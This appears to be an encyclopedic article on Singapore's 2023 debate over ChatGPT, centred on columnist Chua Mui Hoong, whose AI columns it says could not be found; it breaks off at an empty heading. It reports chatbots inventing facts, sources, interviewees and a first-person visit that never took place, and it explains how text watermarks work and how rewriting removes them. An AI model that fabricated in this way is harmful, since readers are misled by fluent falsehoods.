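# Chua Mui Hoong's 2023 Straits Times columns on ChatGPT

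## Chua Mui Hoong, The Straits Times and the arrival of ChatGPT

Chua Mui Hoong is a Singaporean journalist and a former opinion editor of The Straits Times, the country's most widely circulated newspaper. In 2023 she wrote columns there in response to ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in ordinary prose. The American company OpenAI had released it to the public on 30 November 2022, and within weeks people were using it to draft essays, letters and newspaper articles, the kind of work Chua had done for about thirty years.

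### A career in the opinion pages

SBS Transit's *Change* (2019), a stock exchange filing, is the most detailed record of Chua's career up to that year. In it, the Singapore bus and rail operator announced that she was joining its board as an independent director. She was 50 and had a degree in English literature from Cambridge and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School. The Singapore government had awarded her an Overseas Merit Scholarship. She joined The Straits Times as a political reporter in January 1991. By 2019 she was the editor responsible for its opinion pages and had written several books, including *Singapore, Disrupted* (2018), so she had spent years editing other people's arguments and making her own before ChatGPT arrived.

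By September 2023 Chua was an associate editor and senior columnist living in Perth, Western Australia, where she had moved that June. She told readers about the move in a column of 22 September, which The Online Citizen, a Singapore news site often critical of the government, reported at length in *ST editor Chua Mui Hoong relocate to Perth in June* (2023). Chua thought a journalist could write about Singapore from abroad, and that distance might even help, but she conceded that "being away can make one lose touch with the pulse of the land". She wrote her 2023 columns as a resident of Singapore until the move and as a migrant after it.

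The Online Citizen also described her as a staunch advocate of the People's Action Party, which has governed Singapore since 1959. It cited a November 2022 column in which she argued that new public flats were affordable by Asian standards, because most first-time buyers spent less than a quarter of their income on loan repayments. She wrote that a new four-room flat cost 6.8 times annual income, a lower ratio than in other Asian cities. A critic, Foong Swee Fong, replied that she had left out cities with lower ratios than Singapore's. The Online Citizen is hostile to her newspaper, and one dispute about housing is not enough to judge whether its description of her is fair. But the column suggests that she usually wrote about domestic policy and used figures to support her arguments.

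Chua is now a pastoral care counsellor in Perth, according to her author page, The Straits Times' *Chua Mui Hoong*. In March 2025, The Straits Times' *Adventures of a 56-year-old intern* (2025) described her start as a trainee in the field, listening to patients, care-home residents, relatives and staff who want emotional or spiritual support. She enjoyed the conversations but struggled with the computer system, and entering data after a ten-minute talk could take her fifteen minutes. She still writes for the paper. The ten most recent titles on her author page cover subjects such as ageing, home cooking, ocean swimming and the art of waiting, and none mentions AI.

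### The newspaper and the state

The Straits Times first appeared on 15 July 1845. Its publisher is SPH Media Trust, a not-for-profit company that took over the newspapers of Singapore Press Holdings, a listed company. *Khaw Boon Wan to step down as SPH Media Trust chairman* (Chin, 2026), by the paper's own reporter, describes the change. Advertising income was falling, and in 2021 the chairman of Singapore Press Holdings warned that shareholders would not tolerate the losses for long and that the media business would shrink over time. The company therefore spun off the newspapers. SPH Media Trust has 16 institutional members, including banks and universities, instead of shareholders, and pays no dividends.

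Much of SPH Media Trust's money comes from the government. In February 2022 Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, promised up to S$180 million a year for five years. Martens (2024) reported in *SPH Media Trust to receive S$260 million funding for FY2024*, on the news site Mothership, that the state paid S$320 million over the financial years 2022 and 2023, although the company had missed some of its performance targets. The ministry, since renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025), told Parliament in a written answer that the sum for financial year 2024 was S$260.6 million, with a further S$28.9 million available if the company met its targets. The ministry described this as in line with the funding agreement, although it is well above S$180 million.

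The state has other holds on the paper besides money. The Newspaper and Printing Presses Act of 1974 makes newspapers depend on a government licence, and a publisher needs official approval to transfer its newspaper business to another entity, according to the communications ministry (MCI, 2022). SPH Media's chairman in 2023 was Khaw Boon Wan, a former Cabinet minister. *SPH Media announces changes to leadership and board, including new managing director* (Chin, 2026) reports that his successor from October 2026, Chan Yeng Kit, is the first chairman in 20 years who has not sat in the Cabinet, though Chan was for many years a permanent secretary, the highest rank in the civil service. The four directors who joined the board of the company's holding arm at the same time include the education ministry's director-general of education (Chin, 2026).

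Members of Parliament on both sides raised concerns about editorial independence as soon as the funding plan appeared. Alex Yam, of the governing party, asked how the ministry would uphold it (MCI, 2022). Pritam Singh, then leader of the opposition, asked how Singaporeans could be sure that political interference would not taint the content. In *Update on discussion with SPH Media Trust on funding support measures*, Singh (2022) reports that Teo stressed the words "up to", meaning that the sum paid would depend on what the company invested in and on its progress reports. These conditions address concerns about waste better than concerns about influence, since the ministry would judge the company's progress.

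Cheong Yip Seng, editor-in-chief from 1987 to 2006, including Chua's first fifteen years at the paper, has described its relationship with the government. He told BiblioAsia, the podcast of Singapore's National Library, that talented journalists will not stay in the profession if they can express only the establishment's opinion, so he had to give them space. He believed that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, understood this: "If the Straits Times has no credibility, it is useless to him." Cheong has an interest in saying so, but in his account the opinion pages had room for real argument even though the government cared what appeared in them.

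Teo said in a March 2025 speech that 73 per cent of readers trust The Straits Times, as Baharudin reported for the paper in *S'poreans still rely on public service media for credible news*. She calls the paper and its broadcasting counterparts "public service media", while The Online Citizen prefers "state media". The government works directly with the paper on some projects. Its agencies collaborate on AskST, a series that deals with misinformation, as Teo told Parliament in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*.

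Chua wrote about ChatGPT in columns, which are signed opinion articles that commit only their writer. The newspaper gives its own position in unsigned editorials. As an associate editor, Chua had more standing inside the paper than an outside contributor, and readers may reasonably assume the paper was comfortable printing her views. However, those views were not the paper's policy, let alone the government's.

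### How the ChatGPT of early 2023 produced text

ChatGPT ran on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first public version used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Such a model is a neural network, which uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn input text into probabilities for what comes next.

Training began with text from the internet and books, which software had split into words and pieces of words. The program received the start of a passage and computed the probability that each item in its vocabulary would come next. The training software then adjusted the program's parameters slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability next time. Engineers measure the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the correct word, so the error falls from about 0.51 at *p* = 0.60 to about 0.11 at *p* =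 0.90. Over hundreds of billions of words, these adjustments also capture spelling, grammar, the usual structure of a letter or news report, and many facts, because all of these help predict the next word.

Suppose a user gives the trained model the opening "The Straits Times first appeared in". The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Next word | Made-up probability |
|---|---|
| 1845 | 0.60 |
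| Singapore | 0.15 |
| July | 0.10 |
| 1854 | 0.05 |
| 1835 | 0.03 |
| anything else | 0.07 |

The program picks one word at random, in proportion to these numbers, so "1845" comes up six times in ten. It adds the word to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities for the word after that. Say a full stop now gets 0.35. The chance of the complete sentence "The Straits Times first appeared in 1845." is then 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21. If the full stop is equally likely after the wrong year, the chance of the same sentence with "1854" is 0.05 × 0.35, or a little under 0.02. That is far rarer, but it is just as good a piece of English, and nothing in its wording would warn a reader. (Operators can make the program favour the likeliest words more strongly, which reduces such slips and makes the prose duller.)

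A model trained only in this way continues a text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it might add five more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI therefore added a second round of training. People wrote example answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Other people then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate scoring program to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, also made-up numbers, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73 per cent. Finally, the language model wrote many more answers, and the training software adjusted it towards those with high scores. This training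 produced the polite, orderly, helpful manner that users noticed at once.

Both rounds of training favoured fluent text, and neither included a step that checked whether each finished statement was true. This causes fabrication, in which a language model presents a false statement, such as an invented fact or source, as true. The founding year of a well-known newspaper appears in many documents, so the right answer gets most of the probability. Very few documents contain the headline of its first lead article, so the probability is spread over hundreds of words, perhaps with none above 0.02, and the program still picks one. Every later word then has to fit the ones before it, which produces a complete and convincing Victorian headline that was never printed. References to books and articles go wrong in the same way, because they follow a very regular format but the details differ for each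 one.

"I do not know" is also a possible continuation, and human ratings made it more likely, but not likely enough. A rater in a hurry may well prefer a confident, well-organised answer to an honest refusal, and may not notice that the answer is wrong. The early ChatGPT also could not search the web, and its training text ended in 2021. Readers in Singapore soon saw the resulting errors. In *Why ChatGPT failed PSLE miserably but passed prestigious law exams*, Cenite (2023), a commentator writing in The Straits Times, mentioned the screenshots of factual errors, wrong sums and lapses of logic that people were sharing, and warned against dismissing the program as a toy because of them.

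### GPT-4 and after

Cenite's article appeared on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that the company called safer and more accurate than the one before. *Written by me, myself, and I* (2023), a column published that month in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes how quickly suspicion had spread in journalism. An editor read an opinion piece from a regular contributor and concluded that ChatGPT had probably written it. The rest of the column's title denies any help from the chatbot.

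GPT-4 produced text by the same basic method, so it could still fabricate, though less often. At first OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, while free users stayed with the older model. When a writer in 2023 reports what "ChatGPT" could or could not do, the date alone does not show which model the writer used.

By late 2026 the best models are far more capable than either. They carry out long tasks as agents, using tools and with little supervision, and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Ordinary offices use agents too. Teo told Parliament about an auditor who had built one to gather key information from company announcements, which used to take her hours.

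## What Chua wrote about machine writing and human capacities

A search for Chua's 2023 columns on ChatGPT found no text, headline or date, and no reliable report of what she argued. The search did not cover every newspaper that reprints Straits Times articles, so the columns may exist, but this is unconfirmed. It is therefore unknown whether she tried the chatbot or what she thought it meant for thinking, journalism and schools. The search also found no later column by her on AI. Her book *Singapore, Disrupted* predates ChatGPT, and its title alone does not show what she thought about technological change.

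Chua's columns on other subjects show how she built an argument and what she thought her writing was for. They are also useful examples for asking whether any case against machine writing depends on a weakness of the 2023 chatbot or would hold however good the program became.

### Her columns on other subjects

A profile of Chua as a company director lists her as opinion editor of The Straits Times from 2011 to 2020.

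Her column of 22 September 2023, about moving to Perth, was largely about loyalty. She admitted to feeling at times like a "quitter", and recalled a 2002 speech in which Goh Chok Tong, then prime minister, criticised young Singaporeans who had gone abroad during a downturn. She answered that people can be loyal to a country without living in it, and that the government itself encouraged Singaporeans to work overseas. She also suggested allowing dual citizenship for people with at least one Singaporean parent. She wrote that she used to be unequivocal that she would fly home if Singapore were in danger, if she thought that her writing, "my one useful talent", could do some good. The Online Citizen took the column to mean that family ties now counted for more with her. She also thought social media had made it easier to write about Singapore from abroad, because it kept her in constant touch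 with friends and contacts there.

Chua's November 2022 column on public housing relied on published figures instead of her own life. Besides her own price-to-income ratio for new four-room flats, she cited a ratio of 4.5 for public flats in general and, for context, the higher ratios for private homes in Singapore, Hong Kong, Beijing and Tokyo. Her critic Foong also used figures from Demographia, which publishes international comparisons of house prices. Those figures showed Singapore's ratio rising from 4.6 in 2019 to 5.8 in 2021. Demographia classes 5.8 as severely unaffordable, and Chua's figure of 6.8 would fall in the same class. In The Online Citizen's report of the dispute, Foong did not accuse Chua of making up a number, and the site did not report a reply from her.

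Both methods appear in a column of 23 November 2024 on hawker food, the cheap cooked meals sold from stalls in Singapore's public food centres. *Hawker culture debate* (Chua, 2024) begins with Chua's breakfasts in Perth, where coffee and toast with kaya, a coconut jam, cost her A$12.50. A similar set with two soft-boiled eggs would have cost about S$3 at a Singapore food centre. When a Singapore chain charged S$7.40 for one, people complained online, and 88 per cent of the 7,425 respondents to an online poll said such a set should not cost more than S$5. Parliament had just passed a motion calling for affordable food and a fair living for hawkers. Chua wondered why hawker culture was under threat in Singapore while restaurants selling the same dishes did well in Perth. The reason given in the column's headline is that customers are unwilling to pay.

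Chua wrote that her parents had emigrated from China in the 1950s and put three children through school by selling fried noodles and other dishes at a stall near an oil refinery at Pasir Panjang. She was proud of these working-class roots and did not want hawker centres to become fashionable or expensive. Her comparison with Perth fits poorly with that wish. As she noted, the minimum wage in Australia was A$24.10 an hour, so the Perth breakfast cost about half an hour's pay at that rate, and most people there cook at home because eating out is expensive. The comparison shows that some customers will pay more for hawker food, but not that a food centre could charge Perth prices and still feed everyone every day, as she wanted it to.

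### What a better model would change

In February 2023, journalists gave ChatGPT questions from the PSLE, the examination that Singapore pupils take at the end of primary school, and found them too hard for the chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT vs Singapore pupils* (2023). This did not prove that machines could not do schoolwork, because a better model could succeed, and later models, which have solved open problems in mathematics, have done so. Invented sources, dull prose and ignorance of events after 2021 were also faults that a better model could fix. They were good reasons for caution in 2023, since a pupil who copied a wrong sum still had a wrong sum, but they did not show what only a person could ever do.

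Chua's worry about losing touch with Singapore is a harder case, although she was writing about herself, not machines. Part of the worry is about information. A program that can search the web can read Singapore's news and public posts as easily as a columnist in Perth can, and it can read far more of them. But someone who has left also stops living with the policies she writes about, and neither she nor a program can make up for that by reading more.

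For the hawker column, too, a good model with web access could collect the prices, the poll result and the record of the debate in Parliament, then draft a competent case for paying more. It could also write that its parents had run a noodle stall at Pasir Panjang, but that would be false. Chua wrote it from experience, so readers learn that someone whose family lived on a hawker's income, and who still plans her visits home around hawker food, thinks customers should pay more.

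For most of the column, Chua's lived experience seems to add little, because the case for higher prices is equally good or bad whoever makes it, and a few breakfasts in Perth are weak evidence anyway. Lived experience matters most where readers have to take the writer's word for something, as in a memoir or an eyewitness report, and much of what newspapers print is not like that. The argument also doesn't require the person who had the experience to write the sentences. Chua could have told a chatbot about the stall and let it draft the paragraph, and the facts would still have been true.

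Writers might then lose their own voice. In a commentary on the National University of Singapore's AI website, Edson Tandoc asked whether a piece that ChatGPT had generated in his style would count as his own writing. Better models make this harder to settle, because they can imitate a writer more closely without the writer doing more of the work.

A person also has to answer for a column, however good the model becomes. After the housing column, Foong knew whose judgement he was disputing. Chua could defend her choice of cities or correct it, and her reputation was at stake either way. An accurate model could have produced the same selective comparison, since every figure in a one-sided table may be right. A better one might have added the cities with lower ratios, but somebody would still have had to decide whether private homes in Hong Kong were a fair comparison for public flats in Singapore,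 and to defend that decision when readers objected.

But the person responsible for an article need not be the one who wrote it. Newspapers already take responsibility for unsigned editorials, and an editor could do the same for machine-written text. So the argument supports having a named person or publisher who will take the blame, but it doesn't show that the author must be human. It also depends on that person checking the work. An editor who has found no mistakes in the last hundred machine drafts will probably read the next one less carefully, so as models become more reliable, editors could end up responsible for articles that nobody has read properly.

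## What teachers, officials and other commentators in Singapore said

ChatGPT became popular in Singapore during the school holidays at the end of 2022, and students were soon showing on social media how it did their homework. The public discussion therefore began with schools, and over the next year it spread to newspapers, government offices and jobs. Hardly anyone publicly supported banning the chatbot. People disagreed more about when pupils were ready for it and who should have to catch its mistakes.

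### Whether to restrict the chatbot or teach with it

In early January 2023, teachers told The Straits Times that they would probably have to set fewer assignments that reward regurgitation and more that require critical thinking. The educators Chia (2023) interviewed for *Teachers v ChatGPT* had not yet seen a case of cheating with the chatbot. Mark Cenite, who teaches media law at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), had asked it to argue for and against capital punishment in an essay in the style of Shakespeare's poetry, and it produced the usual arguments in good order. He suggested that students apply those arguments to a particular case instead, because "AI can't do something that original yet". Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University (SMU), proposed letting the chatbot write drafts for students to criticise and refine. Both exercises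 become harder to run as the program improves, because a stronger model can argue a particular case and write drafts that need less correction.

Members of Parliament asked the education minister, Chan Chun Sing, about ChatGPT on 6 February. His official reply, the Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies/ChatGPT* (2023), compared the chatbot to a calculator, which helps pupils with mathematics, though they must still learn basic operations first. Chan said ChatGPT would likewise be useful only to students who had mastered basic concepts and thinking skills. He acknowledged that, unlike a calculator, AI tools may not give a single fixed answer. Another difference is that a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can complete the whole assignment. His comparison is a good reason to teach the basics first, but it does little to help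 teachers decide what homework to set afterwards.

To catch cheating, Chan relied mainly on teachers who knew their students' work well enough to notice an uncharacteristic answer. Universities and polytechnics also used detection software. Mothership (2023) reported that when an MP pressed him on the rules, Chan replied that working out an answer matters more than having one to submit. Pupils in schools sat online examinations under supervision on a secured network, and universities and polytechnics supervised candidates remotely, according to the ministry's *ChatGPT and other artificial intelligence technologies* (2023).

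Another MP, Rachel Ong, asked whether such a tool could help students who had no access to tutoring. In *Leveraging on Artificial Intelligence technology similar to ChatGPT to support learning* (2023), the ministry approved of using it to explain concepts, generate practice questions and find errors in a student's work, but not to replace a teacher, because its output could be wrong or biased. This is somewhat at odds with the calculator rule, since a student who needs a concept explained has not mastered it and would have trouble noticing a wrong explanation. The students Ong asked about would probably get less from the chatbot than those who were already doing well.

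Looi Chee Kit and Wong Lung Hsiang, researchers at the National Institute of Education, which trains Singapore's teachers, published an optimistic commentary on 7 February 2023, *ChatGPT can disrupt education, but it need not be all bad*. They blamed much of the anxiety about ChatGPT on an overemphasis on graded tests and on the expectation that students do everything unaided. They wanted schools to teach pupils to ask good questions. For example, they wrote that a child preparing for a class visit to a butterfly garden will learn more by looking up the life cycle of a butterfly than by looking up a butterfly joke. In their own classes, ChatGPT wrote lesson plans on the water cycle based on different theories of learning. The plans were plausible but superficial, and student teachers had to criticise and improve them.

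Their commentary of 2 March was more cautious. Wong and Looi (2023), in *ChatGPT could be partners in education if we overcome these challenges*, wrote that students must be able to write an essay from scratch before they can improve a machine's draft. An advanced student would see the faults in the draft and learn by editing it, but a weaker one who could not write anything better might as well let the chatbot do the homework. They feared this would create a new digital divide. Wong told The Straits Times in April that ChatGPT could write compositions on a par with those of middle- to high-performing secondary school students. By that estimate, many secondary pupils were already unable to improve the chatbot's drafts, and their number would grow as the models got better.

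Sandra Davie, who writes on education for The Straits Times, took the most permissive view. In *Ban ChatGPT in schools?*, Davie (2023) replied to e-mails from a mother and a junior college teacher. The mother had caught her son and his friend using the chatbot for a school essay and was puzzled that the ministry allowed it. The teacher suspected her students of doing the same and asked whether she now also had to worry about AI-generated homework. Davie answered that a ban would fail because pupils have phones, and that detection tools were inaccurate and easy to fool by changing a few words. Her main reason for allowing ChatGPT was that pupils would encounter such tools throughout their lives and needed practice with them.

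For homework, Davie proposed bringing back oral examinations, in which students defend what they have written. She called this a quick solution. Oral examinations test understanding well, but giving 40 students ten minutes each would take a teacher nearly seven hours for one essay, and the teacher who wrote to Davie was already short of time. That teacher later told her that she and some colleagues were planning to have students compare their essay outlines with the chatbot's, which takes less work to organise.

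Some teachers were already using ChatGPT in their lessons. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT* (2023), a guide for parents published the same day as Davie's column, described a chemistry teacher, Leung Yulun, who had his students check the chatbot's answers. When one was wrong, he showed them that asking the question in smaller parts gave the right answer. Kenneth Yee, an English teacher, had students collect descriptive phrases about festivals from the chatbot and then add their own. In March, the ministry had issued guidance asking teachers to check the chatbot's answers against other sources and to remind students to say when they had used it. Wong thought primary school pupils should not use it yet, because they first had to learn to read, write and count with little help from tools. The teachers were enthusiastic early adopters describing their own lessons, and nobody had measured whether their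 students learned more.

The National University of Singapore (NUS) left the decision to individual instructors, so a student might have to use ChatGPT in one course and avoid it in another. The workgroup behind its 2023 policy, *Policy For Use of AI in TL* (2024), advised instructors to allow ChatGPT where it advanced the goal of an assignment and forbid it where it defeated that goal. The workgroup agreed with Davie about detectors, which it thought could at best suggest which students to look at more closely, and it recommended in-person examinations for basic skills.

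### Cheating, falsehood and lost jobs

Schools worried most about cheating because they grade individuals, but Lim (2023) was more worried about readers. In *Human or bot?*, a Straits Times commentary of 7 February, she pointed out that websites constantly make people prove they are human, with puzzles about traffic lights and squiggly letters, while nothing obliges a machine to identify itself. Her example was CNET, a technology news site that had published a series of AI-written articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", including an explanation of compound interest with at least five significant errors. She also cited a Northwestern University test in which medical researchers took 32 per cent of ChatGPT's invented abstracts for real ones. She thought that telling ordinary readers to be more discerning "rings hollow" if experts could be fooled.

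Lim wanted labels and watermarks. A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words and punctuation, and OpenAI had developed one but apparently not put it to use. A language model picks each word partly at random, and one way to make a watermark is to bias that choice. The operator uses a secret key to put half the vocabulary on a favoured list, which changes from word to word, and makes the model more likely to pick words from the list. A person writing without the key would pick a favoured word about half the time, or around 100 times in a 200-word passage. If a checker with the key counts 130, the odds against getting that many by chance are more than ten thousand to one. Readers wouldn't notice the pattern, but a student can destroy it by rewriting enough of the passage, and the method does not work on text from a model whose maker never added a watermark.

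A duty to disclose would have been enough at CNET, without a watermark, because the publisher knew who had written the articles and chose a vague byline. Lim was interested in China's rules, in force since 10 January 2023, which forbade people to delete or conceal watermarks on AI content. She conceded that such rules might work only where users have to register under their real names.

By June, Lim was asking for stronger digital literacy after all. SMU (2023) summarised a commentary in which she warned that ready-made answers from AI search services could weaken critical thinking, and urged users to check them against other sources. She had not necessarily changed her mind, since labels take time and people were already using these services. Still, her February argument that a convincing falsehood gives readers no reason to start checking also applies to her June advice.

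Cenite trusted users more. In his March column he called for a new kind of digital literacy and for letting people experiment. His students were using ChatGPT to brainstorm ideas for class projects and knew they could not simply paste in the output. His disagreement with Lim is smaller than it looks. Cenite's students had opened the chatbot themselves and knew what they were reading, so they could learn its weaknesses by experimenting. CNET's readers had no such chance because they did not know they were reading a tool's output.

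In a July commentary, Jason Grant Allen and Ong Li Min of SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance discussed the use of ChatGPT in the public service, where errors matter more because accountability and legitimacy are paramount. They cited flawed answers and wanted people to check the output. SMU (2023) also summarised the commentary.

Vikram Khanna was the commentator most concerned with the economy. In *The coming creative destruction from AI*, published on 30 March, Khanna (2023) wrote that AI could have a bigger impact than China's entry into the World Trade Organization. He had watched AI tools write a film script about Lee Kuan Yew, translate it into Chinese and turn a hand-drawn sketch into a working website, each in under a minute. He was also struck by the pace of improvement, as GPT-4 had scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar examination, while its predecessor had scored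 in the bottom 10 per cent. Examination scores are weak evidence about jobs, because lawyers do many things the bar examination does not test, but such a large jump within one generation of the software was a fair reason to expect further improvement.

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, was calmer. He predicted at a technology summit that year that AI would disrupt both blue- and white-collar work and that workers would have to adapt, but he did not expect a "jobless future", NBC Chicago reported. Both men could be right, since many people can lose good jobs while the economy still has plenty of work.

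Rice Media, a Singapore online magazine, joked at its own expense about AI taking jobs by publishing an article written by ChatGPT, *The Impact of AI on Singaporean Journalists*. The editors had asked for 800 words in the magazine's style about AI taking over journalists' jobs, with quotations and interviews. The article opens with Jane, a journalist of over 20 years who stares at her screen, afraid of losing her job to AI. It also features worried colleagues and two AI experts from NUS, all of them, like Jane, invented. A note at the end explains that ChatGPT wrote the whole text and that humans only edited it. The article is undated, but it describes ChatGPT as a prototype, which suggests that it dates from the chatbot's first months.

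A line at the top warned that all the names were made up, but readers could easily mistake it for the usual notice about protecting sources. The prose is fluent and repetitive. Jane and a reporter called Gan have both been journalists for over 20 years and have both "always prided" themselves on their stories. The article is also inconsistent, with an invented Ms Lim agreeing with the concerns of a Mr Tan who has not expressed any. One invented expert praises AI for correcting factual errors with high accuracy. The article shows how easily a publisher could print interviews that never took place, which was Lim's worry. It does not show what Singapore's journalists thought or, since the editors had requested interviews, how often ChatGPT invented people unasked. The editors called ChatGPT more toy than tool, the attitude that Cenite thought foolish.

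### What people would still do

In December 2022, NUS's philosophy department posted an article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on its website. According to the article's summary, such tools might not be able to take over from humans "just yet". Many of the early answers were similarly limited to the present. Cenite expected creativity to keep graduates valuable because AI could not yet be original. Chan told Parliament that students would need to "discover, distil, and discern", and listed skills that technology would not easily replace, including managing relationships and working across cultures. Wong and Looi compared the user to a military commander who uses machines as scouts and advisers but makes the decisions himself. This works only if the commander has better judgment than his advisers, a condition Wong and Looi worried weaker students might not meet.

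Edson Tandoc, who teaches writing at NTU, gave an answer that depends less on the program's limits. In *We Must Become Better Writers In An Age Of ChatGPT*, he describes sending his students to Fort Siloso, a coastal fort on the island of Sentosa, and giving them a week to write about the visit. He secretly added an article by ChatGPT to the anonymous copies that they reviewed. Many found it decent and logical, but one thought it too dry and another said that it "didn't have a soul". Tandoc then asked the chatbot for a version in the first person. It was more engaging but dishonest, since it described a visit that had never happened, with a knowledgeable guide greeting the writer at the entrance. Chua's fear of losing touch with Singapore suggests that she also valued being present, although she was not discussing machines.

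Tandoc's other reason was that people learn to write by struggling with it, so a student who has a model write the sentences loses the practice. This holds however good the model is, but it applies more to students than to working writers and assumes that students will still need the skill. Three writing lecturers at NTU, Frattarola, Tan and Ho (2023), made a narrower claim in *ChatGPT’s Impact On Thinking And Writing*, published on a civil service website in September. They thought that nobody should rush to replace the human writer for articles such as their own.

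### The same arguments in 2026

In 2023, an NUS instructor could decide that a course had no place for ChatGPT. From August 2026, the university requires all undergraduates, whatever their subject, to take at least two AI courses before they graduate, according to The Star's *NUS makes AI courses compulsory, gives all students and staff free ChatGPT* (2026). One is a first-year course, Applied Generative AI: From Prompting to Evaluation, which NUS developed with computing and design staff. CNA's *NUS students to get ChatGPT access; AI module compulsory for incoming freshmen* (2026) reported that a partnership with OpenAI gives all students and staff an education version of ChatGPT from 31 August. Instructors may still forbid the chatbot in particular assignments.

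Other institutions are doing much the same. NTU plans to build AI into 40 per cent of the courses in its undergraduate degrees by 2030, up from 5 per cent, according to its *Empowering students to thrive in the age of AI* (2026). The education minister, Desmond Lee, announced in May that new students at all universities, polytechnics and technical institutes would take compulsory AI modules from the 2027 academic year, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to embed baseline AI skills across all higher education courses* (2026). Most of these students will have finished secondary school, so the policy is consistent with Chan's rule that the basics come first, but it does not settle whether or how 12-year-olds should use AI.

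When asked in August 2026 whether students had used AI to cheat in examinations, the ministry confirmed cases that broke the rules of universities and polytechnics, "including in assessments". Its reply, *Reports from IHLs on Use of AI to Cheat in Examinations* (2026), did not say how many cases there were, so it is unclear how common the problem is. In *AI has changed the way my students write and that worries me* (2026), Kennedy Albar, a university lecturer, is more concerned about students who may be breaking no rule but come to believe that having well-phrased answers is the same as developing genuine knowledge. Wong and Looi had expected weaker students to hand their homework to a chatbot knowingly, because they could not do better. A student who mistakes the chatbot's knowledge for his own is harder to help, since he sees no reason to change.

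Khanna now wants more protection for workers. In *Singapore's AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (2026), he welcomed the government's spending on AI but complained that its support for people who lose their jobs covers only those who earned up to S$5,000 a month. The professionals most exposed to AI, such as programmers and financial analysts, often earn more. He proposed wage insurance, modelled on an American scheme that paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. He cited research in which displaced workers earned on average 33 per cent less in their next job. A copywriter whose monthly pay fell by that much from S$8,000 would earn S$5,360, and the insurance would add S$1,320. In June, Khanna interviewed the economist Michael Spence for *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026). Spence expected businesses to adopt AI more slowly than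 enthusiasts think, and warned against counting only the tasks that AI can replace, because cheaper services also create new demand.

The Straits Times itself took up the question that Rice Media had joked about. On 27 September, Ho and Au Yong (2026) wrote in *AI and the latest, most existential opportunity to lay down journalism’s role* that machines already produce summaries and rewrite press releases much faster than journalists, and sometimes better. They argued that machines will replace journalists in newsrooms that treat news as a commodity to be made quickly and cheaply. They wanted the paper to concentrate on "what AI can never do" and to protect its readers' trust. They put trust in The Straits Times at just under 80 per cent, against 37 per cent for news in general in the Reuters Institute's latest survey. This comparison favours the paper, because people often trust a newspaper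 they know more than news in general.

"Never" is a much stronger claim than the "yet" Cenite used in 2023, and claims about what AI cannot do have held up poorly since then. The essay's argument about trust is stronger, but a trusted newsroom can also publish machine-written articles under its own name, so trust protects the newspaper more than its writers' jobs.

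## What tests, surveys and experiments found

### Two newsroom tests from early 2023

In early 2023, editors at TODAY, a Singapore news site, wondered whether ChatGPT could make their journalists obsolete. Si Yuan, a creative writing student working for them, polished an essay, an opinion column and a piece of fiction that she had written at 16 or 17. She then had ChatGPT write three pieces with similar content and sent all six to Barrie Sherwood, a novelist who teaches creative writing at NTU. He knew that a person had written three of them and ChatGPT the rest. According to her report, which Malay Mail reprinted that February, he identified the writer correctly in every pair.

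Sherwood found the opinion columns hardest to tell apart. He first expected the chatbot's column to be the one with bad grammar and misused idioms, but then the lack of errors in the other made him suspicious. The student's column jumped between formal words and slang, while ChatGPT's was clearer and better organised but had less original arguments. He said he would have reversed his decision if he had known that the program learned from online chats and forums instead of newspapers and encyclopaedias. He recognised the chatbot's essay because it was "so polished". He thought the chatbot's story was lifeless, with characters who did one thing after another and little plot to connect the events.

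Someone guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. A bigger weakness is that Sherwood recognised two of the student's pieces largely by their mistakes, so a careful adult writer might have fooled him. He also knew that half the pieces came from a machine, an advantage newspaper readers usually lack. A fair test today would need a current model, experienced writers and many judges who did not know how many pieces were machine-made.

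That same month, The Straits Times tested ChatGPT on questions from three years of PSLE papers. Its journalists did not mark the compositions because they considered this subjective and outside their expertise.

| Year of paper | Mathematics (out of 100) | Science (out of 100) | English comprehension (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 2021 | 10 | 21 | 13 |
| 2022 | 21 | 21 | 10 |

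The chatbot could not read graphics or charts, so the journalists gave it zero for questions that needed them. These made up about 70 per cent of the science papers. It scored 74 per cent on the science questions it could attempt, so it failed science mainly because of the graphics and charts. In mathematics, it could attempt just over half of each paper but scored only 37 per cent on that part.

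Some of the mathematical mistakes were very basic. ChatGPT added 60,000, 5,000, 400 and 3 and got 65,503 instead of 65,403. It gave the tenths digit of 7.654 as 5 instead of 6, and the average of four race times as 14.7 seconds instead of 14.2. A program that predicts likely text can easily produce a number that looks right but isn't. Irfan Musthapa, who runs a mathematics tuition centre, suggested that the PSLE was unusual in asking pupils to make informed guesses using varied strategies. That might explain ChatGPT's trouble with the harder problems, but not its mistake in a simple sum. In the English papers, it struggled with inference and with words that have several meanings, and took "value" to mean monetary value.

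Cenite pointed out that ChatGPT had also passed four law school exams at the University of Minnesota, a final exam at Stanford's medical school and a business test at Wharton. An exam's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a language model.

Results like these go out of date quickly. ChatGPT got the same sum right when the news site Insider tried it later, according to the parenting site theAsianparent. OpenAI may have improved the program in the meantime, or the answer may have changed by chance, because ChatGPT's word choice is partly random. One attempt at each question is not enough to tell which. Later models can also read images, which removes the main reason for the low science scores.

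### How many people used chatbots

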